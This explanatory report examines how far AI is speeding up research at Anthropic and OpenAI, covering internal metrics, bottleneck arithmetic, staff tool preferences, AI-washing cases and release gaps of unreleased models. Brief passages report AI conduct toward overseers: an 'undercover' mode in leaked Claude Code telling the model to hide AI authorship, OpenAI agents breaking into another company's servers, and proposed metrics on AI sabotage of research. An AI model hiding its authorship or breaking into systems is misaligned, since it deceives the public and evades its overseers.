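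Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement. It found 129 moments, in sessions from January to March 2026, when a researcher working on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

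Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, which made winning easier. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the researcher's choice left room for improvement in a quarter of ordinary moments, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 31% overall. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than either percentage alone.

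Timed tests don't need a judge to score them. Anthropic gives each new Claude release code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run.

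Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People and agents were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two people closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A clear score lets agents test one idea after another without asking anyone whether they are making progress, but a lot of research has no such score.

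### The test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which would double the earlier rate of progress.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic again concluded that it had not reached a sustained 2x acceleration.

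These comparisons have different baselines. Progress could be twice as fast as in 2018–2024 because a company has far more chips and staff, even without any help from AI. A company can't repeat the same year without AI, so any answer to whether progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI is partly an estimate.

Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the 2x threshold. Crossing it could bring stricter safeguards and closer scrutiny, so the company has a reason to demand strong proof before concluding that it has. It also has a reason to emphasize acceleration, because the business plan in its prospectus is built around AI that improves AI. Modesty alone therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's conclusion that it was still below 2x, but that conclusion does limit what readers should infer from the company's larger numbers.

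### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had, by its own measurements, met its goal of having an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

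OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts past sessions by outcome, to measure whether agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. The analysis groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

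That proportion covers only successes. If agents succeeded on 60 of 100 such tasks (the 60 is invented) and people stepped in on 33 of those 60, agents would have completed 27 of the 100 without help. Any estimate of how much agents do alone therefore needs both the success rate and the intervention rate.

The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern can need steering. But a task of four to eight hours is at most one working day, and OpenAI's definition extends to work of a few days. OpenAI observes that more complex tasks need more steering, so the longest tasks in its definition probably need more.

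OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The 3.1 agent-workdays would add 31% to the organisation's effort if an hour of agent time were worth a tenth of a researcher's hour, and would roughly quadruple it if the two were worth the same.

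Spending has also risen. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found increases in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and the monitoring of experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

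Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from how often researchers ask other people for help, rather than from a model's ratings. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is informal, but it would be hard to explain if the agents were useless. It concerns delays that have been removed, so it shows little about the quality of the research.

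Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed a hundredfold rise, over six months, in the share of its computing power used to write internal code. That share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would be very different levels of use. In either case, the figure measures the computing power used for coding, and OpenAI's research output may have grown at a very different rate.

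### The bottleneck calculation

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a rule for computer systems, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

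The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old. If a research team spends 40% of its time on coding and AI makes coding five times faster, the new total is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the old one, so the team works 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times as fast. If coding became fifty times faster, the team would work only about 1.64 times as fast, and even if coding took no time, it would work only about 1.67 times as fast.

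If reviewing the AI's code adds a tenth of the job's original time, the total rises from 0.68 to 0.78 of that time and the speed-up falls to about 1.28x. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

A 4x gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a gain of less than 2x for the company. By the same formula, staff would need the 4x gain on two-thirds of all the work to double the company's overall speed. The respondents to Anthropic's poll may have been thinking mostly of the parts of their projects where they use Claude, even though the question was about output.

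Most of the other figures fit the same pattern. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people delayed the rest. OpenAI's agents could run for three times as many hours as its researchers work and still need someone to step in on most of the longer tasks. A hundredfold rise in the share of computing power could start from a tiny base, and some of the new computing would go to low-value work. An outsider therefore can't show that a company has contradicted itself merely by comparing a large number with a small one, though this doesn't prove that the claims are accurate.

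The formula rests on the strong assumptions that the mix of work is fixed and that the steps happen in sequence. In practice, a researcher can read papers while an agent writes code, or choose projects that involve more coding because coding now takes less time. Those adjustments could raise the gain above 1.47x. Limited computing power reduces the gain, because an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week will still take a week, however quickly someone wrote the code. OpenAI names computing power as a limit on progress that may grow more important as other limits ease.

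### Evidence from developers outside the laboratories

Researchers outside the companies can randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the results, a comparison missing from the companies' published figures. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

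The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's and few of the developers had agents that could work alone for hours. The sample was also small, and maintaining a mature open-source project differs from running experiments at an AI company. We can't infer from the trial how fast anyone at Anthropic works in late 2026.

The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more relevant to staff surveys. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working at 1.25 times normal speed, but they took 19% longer, which means 0.84 times. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, the 4x gain they reported was really about 2.7x. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other people using better tools, but the example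 shows that a survey can badly misstate the size of a real gain.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but had a selection problem. By early 2026, some developers did not want to take part if it meant working without AI, and some participants held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. The raw results suggested a modest speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable and said it would change the design.

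A trial in which people withhold tasks will probably underestimate the benefit of AI. If a developer has ten tasks and withholds the four on which AI would save the most time, the trial measures AI only on the six where it helps least. Enthusiasts who decline to take part have a similar effect. The problem would be worse inside an AI company, where many staff have reorganised their work around agents and would be unlikely to agree to give them up for half their tasks. The company could reduce this selection problem by ordering staff to take part, which METR could not do, but this would hinder the company's own research.

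Faster work by individuals also doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation delivers more. The Harvard study of firms that adopted coding agents found more code but no significant rise in releases. An AI laboratory might do better, since it can turn code into experiments as well as products, but it too needs reviews, approvals and meetings to get from finished code to a useful result.

### Whether the company data show acceleration

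Anthropic relies on several imperfect measures, all of which suggest that AI is speeding up its research. Code volume rose, staff reported large gains, Claude needed less correction, and newer models did better on fixed research tasks. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from repeated small improvements, in which researchers scale something up, find what breaks, fix it and try again. It says Claude is good at this work, so each person can direct much more of it even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well.

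The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence of a speedup if they share the same flaws. Most of them record activity, or how well a model performs one step, and nearly all would rise if staff simply gave agents more to do. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter has a similar weakness. It reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI points out that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. That growth would allow more experiments even if the researchers were no more productive.

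Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, used a model of bottlenecks to estimate how much researchers' overall productivity has risen, given Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. His calculation shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In one version, a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other work, and every research result requires a fixed amount of each. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the number of results, by spending all their time on the other work. Those results would need twice as much code as before.

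Anthropic reported eight times as much code. On these assumptions, the results didn't require at least six of every eight lines. Either much of the code has little value, or the required amounts aren't fixed and researchers are substituting code for other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If the second explanation is right, the extra code speeds up research somewhat, and the strict version of the model underestimates the speedup.

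Trial and error also has limits as a substitute for thought. One comment on Kwa's post describes a business that can now test more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and the conclusion are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. The dispute is mainly about how easily researchers can make this substitution, and Anthropic's code figures aren't enough to settle it.

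Access to non-public evidence doesn't necessarily settle how much AI speeds up a company's research. METR's researchers saw such evidence from inside Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Precise speed-ups derived from the public figures therefore warrant caution, since even the people with the best view of the data were unsure how to interpret it.

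The evidence makes some acceleration likely. Agents do work that researchers used to do, staff notice it, and the falling demand for technical support is hard to dismiss. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. A 4x median in a staff poll is weak evidence against Anthropic's own judgement that the speedup across the whole company is below 2x.

### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

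Chan and colleagues set out 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated, whether this speeds up AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. They rate how easy each metric would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The last column of the table shows what outsiders could check.

| No. | Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | What outsiders could check |
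|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI performance on research and engineering tests | High | Low | Yes, for released models |
| 2 | Humans, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes, for released models |
| 3 | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate | Yes, for released models |
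| 5 | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Partly, from published results |
| 6 | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Only if the company lets outsiders run the survey |
| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | No |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| 9 | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No, except in code the company publishes |
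| 10 | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No, unless an incident becomes public |
| 11 | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Headcount, roughly |
| 12 | How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High | Roughly, from spending |
| 13 | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Partly, if accounts separate the costs |
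| 14 | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |

The first and fourth metrics already appear in system cards. They show what a model can do in a test, which may differ from what it does in real research, where goals are vaguer, the work takes longer and more people are involved. Outsiders can repeat such tests only on released models, so they can't use them to measure the release gap.

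The fifth metric comes closest to measuring progress directly. If a model reaches a fixed score with half the computing power it took last year, efficiency has doubled. A large and sustained increase in the rate of improvement would suggest that progress was accelerating, but it would not show that AI was the cause, because better data, new ideas from people or larger training runs could have the same effect.

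Time tracking, the eighth metric, would provide a value for p in the bottleneck formula, which is missing from both companies' figures and which outsiders currently have to guess. Software would classify what a researcher is doing on screen, such as writing code, instructing an agent, reviewing its work or sitting in an online meeting. It would not capture thinking done away from a screen, and staff might reasonably object to the surveillance.

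Companies would have to collect most of the metrics themselves, and Chan and colleagues accept that outsiders might find the results hard to verify. For example, a company could understate automation because it fears government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies corroborate what they can and that companies hire outside organisations to run surveys with a standard method. They recommend reporting the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and perhaps publishing them only as totals for the whole industry.

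They name two metrics that third parties could start estimating now. Public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn give some idea of how many researchers a company employs, and spending estimates show roughly how it divides its computing power. Both are hard to interpret. Headcount might fall as AI takes over the work, or rise because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some steps. Spending estimates can't show in detail what the chips are used for, so they may miss the shift towards internal agents that would be the best sign of automation.

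The share of research spending that goes to computing can also rise without any increase in automation. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, it spends $6 billion out of $7 billion on computing, or about 86%. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for this reason. A rising share would be stronger evidence of automation if researchers were also spending less time on coding and more of the computing power were going to internal agents.

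Anthropic's September figures already cover part of this list. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12%. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. Anthropic also proposes that other laboratories regularly publish comparable figures. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons could still mislead, because companies might define tasks differently or credit AI by different rules.

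Many of the metrics also show a worrying level of automation only after the company has reached it. They may barely change even when a crucial task is automated. If AI did everything except choose research directions, and then learned to do that too, the share of automated work would rise only slightly, while progress might speed up enormously.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that it is hard in practice to decide what value of such a metric indicates excessive risk. Chan and colleagues set no clear limit, and the paper finds that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, AI's role in development and oversight but has not proposed thresholds at which they would trigger restrictions. Anthropic's 2x test does set a threshold for overall acceleration, but no published formula connects it to the 26% of work that Claude leads or to the 4x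 that Anthropic's staff reported.

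## Marketed products compared with the tools and labour actually used

A company can truthfully report that its staff rely on AI without saying whose AI they use. Some technology companies sell a coding tool while many of their engineers use a competitor's. Anthropic's staff have had a version of Claude Code with instructions that customers did not get. A few firms have sold customers or investors "automation" that people were doing by hand, and regulators and prosecutors have taken action over this last practice.

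### Staff who use a rival's coding tool

Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In December 2025 it began giving Claude Code to thousands of its own employees, including designers and project managers, according to Mint's *Microsoft turns its back on Claude Code*, which relays reporting by The Verge. In January it invited employees in Experiences + Devices, the division behind Windows, Microsoft 365 and Outlook, to use Claude Code too. Clubic's *C'est le comble pour Microsoft, qui fait adopter Claude Code* reports that 91% of Microsoft's engineering teams were already using Copilot, and that software engineers in the division had to use both tools and submit comparisons. It adds that Microsoft might sell Claude Code to its cloud customers if the results were good.

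A Microsoft spokesperson told LeadDev that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" to understand the market. The required comparisons support that explanation. PC Gamer's *If you use GitHub Copilot in the future* describes earlier tests in Microsoft's developer division in 2025, after which the company chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for paying Copilot users. Microsoft had a financial interest in Anthropic as well as in its own products. In November 2025 it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

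In May 2026 Microsoft told its Experiences + Devices division to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code by 30 June, the last day of its financial year. Staff were to move to Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that runs from the command line. Rajesh Jha, who led the division, wrote in a memo that Microsoft had offered both tools to benchmark them in real work, and that it could shape Copilot CLI to suit its own code and security requirements. Mint reports that Microsoft also wanted to cut costs and that its developers had preferred Claude Code. Microsoft gave Fortune no comment for *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026). Staff could still choose Anthropic's models inside Copilot CLI.

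Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more direct in November, when he explained on a podcast why Microsoft had no quick response to Claude Code. "The thing that hit us", he said, was Anthropic's work on its model, which moved coding from the editor to the command line (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). Chief executives seldom admit that a competitor surprised them, so the remark deserves some weight, although Microsoft is also an investor in Anthropic.

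Amazon at first restricted outside tools and later allowed them. It released its own coding tool, Kiro, in July 2025, and in October it marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months. Slashdot's *Amazon Tells Its Engineers* (2025) adds that Claude Code briefly had the same label, which Amazon reversed after a reporter asked about it. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo from that November in which Amazon told engineers it did not plan to support more third-party AI development tools.

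By February 2026 Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production work, even though the company had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* reports that about 1,500 employees supported adopting Claude Code in one internal forum thread. Some of the people who complained were supposed to sell Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. One employee warned that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

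Amazon relented in May, making Claude Code available immediately and promising Codex for the following week, both through Bedrock. Futurism's headline, *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough*, overstates what Amazon said. The executive who announced the change wrote that the company was "expanding the agentic AI tools available", and a spokesperson said teams were still primarily using Kiro, with 83% of engineers relying on it. Amazon had earlier put Kiro's share at roughly 70%.

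The 83% is compatible with heavy use of Claude Code, because one engineer can use both. Kiro also runs on Claude models, so the engineers who complained already had Anthropic's AI in some form and were objecting to the software around it or to the limits on their choice.

At Meta, the number of staff using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in 2026 to about 30,000 by the autumn. Over the same period Microsoft cut its projected internal spending on Anthropic's models, which had been at least $1 billion a year, by more than a third. These figures all come from The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta And Microsoft Reportedly Trim Anthropic Reliance*, TechRadar's *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* and Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* repeat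 them.

Job cuts in the spring explain part of Meta's fall, and a push towards in-house tools explains more of it. One of those tools, MetaCode, has passed 30,000 users, some of whom may also use Claude Code. Microsoft cut only a projection, so its actual spending may still have risen. Meta also used Claude, a competitor's AI, to help develop Muse, an AI agent for consumers, then switched to its own models for the launch.

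The evidence on Apple and Google is thinner. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter with a long record of covering Apple, said in January 2026 that the company relied heavily on Anthropic's models for internal product development and ran custom versions on its own servers. This is one reporter's account. Google's engineers have the in-house assistant that AI Frontiers described, so they have less need for an outside tool, but some may still use one.

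### What staff preferences reveal about quality

When engineers can use two tools for free and most choose one, they probably find it better for their work. Microsoft's case is the most informative because its engineers tried Copilot and Claude Code side by side, and the company had good reason to want them to prefer Copilot. But Microsoft has not published the comparisons, and the evidence that engineers preferred Claude Code comes from unnamed sources and, less directly, from Nadella's remarks.

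An engineer who doesn't pay the bill may choose a tool that is slightly better but far more expensive, while a customer with a fixed budget could sensibly choose the cheaper one. A company may also withdraw a tool because of its cost, so withdrawal is poor evidence that the tool is bad. Microsoft dropped Claude Code in one division just as a financial year ended, and staff there had apparently liked it so much that their use cost more than the budget allowed.

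Some restrictions on employees' use of AI stem from concerns about data retention rather than quality or price. In June 2026 Microsoft limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Anthropic stores what users send to the model for at least 30 days, and flagged content for up to two years. A company with valuable source code might object to that.

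Companies can also have good reason to make staff use the weaker product. Engineers who use their employer's tool every day find its faults and can easily report them to the team that builds it. Amazon gave this reason in its November memo, and Microsoft asked developers to report problems with Copilot CLI before they lost access to Claude Code. A high rate of internal use may therefore show that the company is working hard to improve a product that still has faults.

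The tools also change quickly. According to Nadella, Copilot had caught up with one competitor, Cursor, before Claude Code changed how developers worked, so a preference recorded in January 2026 is weak evidence about which product to buy in November.

### Adoption targets and spending limits

Amazon's 83% and Microsoft's 91% are shares of people or teams that use a tool at all. Employers can easily raise such figures, and many have been trying to. Angelo reports that Uber ranked its teams by AI use on leaderboards and then spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" to show which colleagues used the most AI. According to Angelo, Amazon was pushing staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge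 by the token.

Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 engineers use its AI tool every week, and management sets a target of 80%. Another 200 engineers then start asking the tool one trivial question a week. The adoption rate rises by a third, from 60% to 80%, and the company meets its target. If the original users each give the tool 20 tasks a week, the weekly total rises from 12,000 tasks to 12,200, an increase of less than 2%.

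Token counts are no harder to inflate. An engineer can ask one agent to fix a fault, or ask five agents to fix the same fault and throw away four of the answers. The second method uses about five times as many tokens. It may occasionally produce a better fix, so not all of the extra use is waste, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of it is.

Amazon seems to have recognised the problem. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October the company told engineers that using more AI does not necessarily mean better work, and that they should recognise when it doesn't help. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes revised guidelines for engineering roles that put results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. Outsiders can't tell from the guidance how much of Amazon's earlier usage was padding, but a company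 would have little reason to issue such a warning if it thought usage reliably indicated the value of the work.

Spending limits lower usage figures. In Microsoft's Cloud and AI division, executives cut the monthly cap on most individuals' AI use from $100,000 to roughly $10,000, according to Asianet Newsable. TechRadar reports that Meta, which had been on course to spend billions on internal AI, introduced token limits and monitoring. A fall in usage after such a change is weak evidence that engineers find the tools less useful.

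OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 21 working days, that would come to more than $12,600, which is above the new cap for most of the Microsoft division. A researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile would reach the cap on the second day. OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, so its staff can use them more heavily than a customer's budget would allow.

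### The staff version of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Customers normally receive the program in a compressed form that is hard to read. That day's release also contained a source map, a file used to turn compressed code back into the original, and outsiders used it to recover roughly half a million lines. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic told reporters that human error in packaging the release, not a security breach, had caused the leak, and that it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

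Developers who analysed the copies found that the program checked whether the user worked at Anthropic. If so, it gave the model extra instructions to verify that its work ran before reporting a task as finished, to report failed tests plainly, and to speak up when a request rested on a misunderstanding. The program also had an "undercover" mode for employees contributing to public software projects, which told Claude to leave out internal code names and any sign that an AI had written the contribution.

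Programmers' comments in the code suggest that Anthropic was testing some of these instructions on staff before deciding whether to give them to everyone. That explanation is less damaging than the suspicion that Anthropic kept the more honest assistant for itself. Software companies commonly test changes this way, and an untested instruction can make a product worse, for instance by making an assistant check so much that it becomes slow and expensive. Anthropic's statement addressed the cause of the leak and its security, but did not explain the differences between the two versions.

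Where the internal and marketed versions differed only in written instructions, the practical gap was probably small. Claude Code lets customers add their own instructions, so any of them could have told it to run the tests before reporting success. The undercover mode matters more to people who study Anthropic from outside, because it makes the company's AI-written contributions to public projects harder to identify.

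The leak also could not show whether Anthropic's staff had a better model, because it exposed the program that runs on a user's computer and sends requests to Claude, not the models, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. A feature that appears in the code may have been switched off or abandoned months earlier. The leak is good evidence that the staff and customer versions differed on that date, but it gives little indication of how much better the staff version worked.

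### Human work sold as automation

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention, and that for a time every installed unit used another company's speech recognition, a fact Presto had not disclosed.

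The dispute over Presto's automation rate was about whether off-site workers counted as human intervention. The company had told investors that its system could take more than 95% of orders without human intervention. In late 2023 Bloomberg drew attention to a filing in which Presto disclosed that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto had by then changed its wording so that the 95% referred to orders taken without help from restaurant staff, which meant both percentages could be true. The distinction might not matter to a restaurant owner, since nobody on the restaurant's payroll was taking the order, but it would matter a great deal to an investor, because a business that needs a person for most orders has very different costs from one that runs on software.

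Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop the violations but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation, the steps it had taken to correct the problem, and its poor finances.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a parallel civil case. Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail site with one tap. Saniger had raised more than $40 million, and according to the indictment he told investors that the app's AI handled over 90% of transactions. Prosecutors alleged that the real automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand, and that Saniger had restricted access to the true figure inside the company. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations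 at trial.

The SEC's first two AI-washing cases, in March 2024, concerned false or unsupported claims about AI rather than hidden human labour. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed that it used AI to turn its clients' data into better investment decisions. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia had told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data, but it kept making similar claims. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

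Amazon's dispute over Just Walk Out is harder to judge. The system uses cameras and sensors to let shoppers leave a store without stopping at a till. The Information reported in 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, against an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon called this account of the reviewers' role inaccurate, saying they mainly labelled video to train and improve the AI and checked only the small minority of visits in which the system could not identify what a shopper had taken.

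The two accounts may partly describe different things. Suppose reviewers check 700 of 1,000 sales and correct the bill in 20 of them. A supporter could call the system 98% automated because the software got 980 bills right, while a critic could call it 30% automated because only 300 sales went through without review. The 20 corrections are invented, and neither side has published the real number. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers were training a system that mostly worked or were essential to its daily operation.

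OpenAI's success rates for its research agents also include tasks in which a person stepped in. OpenAI disclosed this, whereas Presto got into trouble for not disclosing similar human involvement.

### When a false claim breaks the law

Under US securities law, the central question is whether a company made a false or misleading statement about something material. The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding what to do. The Federal Trade Commission similarly asks whether a claim is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and whether it would affect their choice of a product.

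The speaker's state of mind also matters. Prosecutors must show that a defendant deliberately deceived investors. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, must show intent or recklessness, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can bring some cases on negligence alone.

Nate's alleged claim fits this test well. The automation rate had a plain meaning because software either completed a purchase or it didn't. Investors were paying for a business that could grow without hiring more people. If the true rate was near zero, a claim of over 90% was false on any reasonable reading.

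Benioff's claim that AI did up to half of the work in some parts of Salesforce would be much harder to prove false, because he never defined a unit of work. He also said "up to", so he could defend the claim if one team had reached 50% for one month. Courts also tend to dismiss general boasts, such as a claim to be transforming the company with AI, as puffery (talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on). An estimate like "pretty much 100%" of code has some protection as an opinion, but speakers can still be liable if they don't believe it or know undisclosed facts that undercut it.

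A company may be able to defend even a precise percentage if it left its terms undefined. A firm accused of inventing a claim that AI writes 90% of its code could point to a counting method that produces that figure, perhaps by including scripts that nobody merged. The regulator would have to show that investors understood the claim differently and that the difference mattered to them. It might matter a lot to investors in a company whose business plan depends on AI that builds AI, but hardly at all to investors in a bank.

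A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if the omission made something the company said misleading. Microsoft could therefore advertise Copilot without mentioning that its engineers were also trying Claude Code. Telling customers that its engineers used only Copilot would have been a problem, but a figure of 91% for teams using Copilot does not mean that those teams used nothing else.

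Exaggerated claims about engineers' use of AI are also harder to discover than the claims at issue in the Presto and Nate cases. Presto disclosed its off-site workers in a filing, and Nate's alleged scheme depended on hundreds of contractors who knew what work they were doing.

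## Unreleased models known from leaks, incidents and employees

US securities law usually lets a company stay silent about an unreleased model, but outsiders have learned of several since 2025. OpenAI announced one to get credit for a result in mathematics. Anthropic exposed another by mistake, and OpenAI had to mention a third after its agents broke into another company's servers. Employees have also talked to reporters. Outsiders can use dates from these cases to estimate how long a company has a model before selling it.

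### Release gaps that outsiders can date

Outsiders can easily date the end of a release gap once a model is on sale. For the start, they usually have only the earliest date for which there is evidence of the model inside the company, and real use may have begun weeks earlier. If outsiders can't match the model to anything that went on sale, the count stops at the last date the model was known to be unreleased. Both problems make the calculated gap too short, so every figure in the table is a lower bound.

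| Model | In internal use by | How the public learned of it | Public release | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | 19 July 2025 | OpenAI announced a contest result that day | None identified | At least 19 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Content-system error, by 27 March 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | At least 42 days |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | 11 May 2026 | Mathematics result in May, incident report on 20 July | None identified | At least 70 days |
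| OpenAI's "even more capable pre-release model" | 11 July 2026 | Statement on the Hugging Face breach, 21 July | None identified | At least 10 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announced a delay that day | 3 September 2026, to a limited set of organisations | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI announced that day that it was holding the model back | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 50 days |
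| "Research" version of Claude | November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | None identified | No usable start date |

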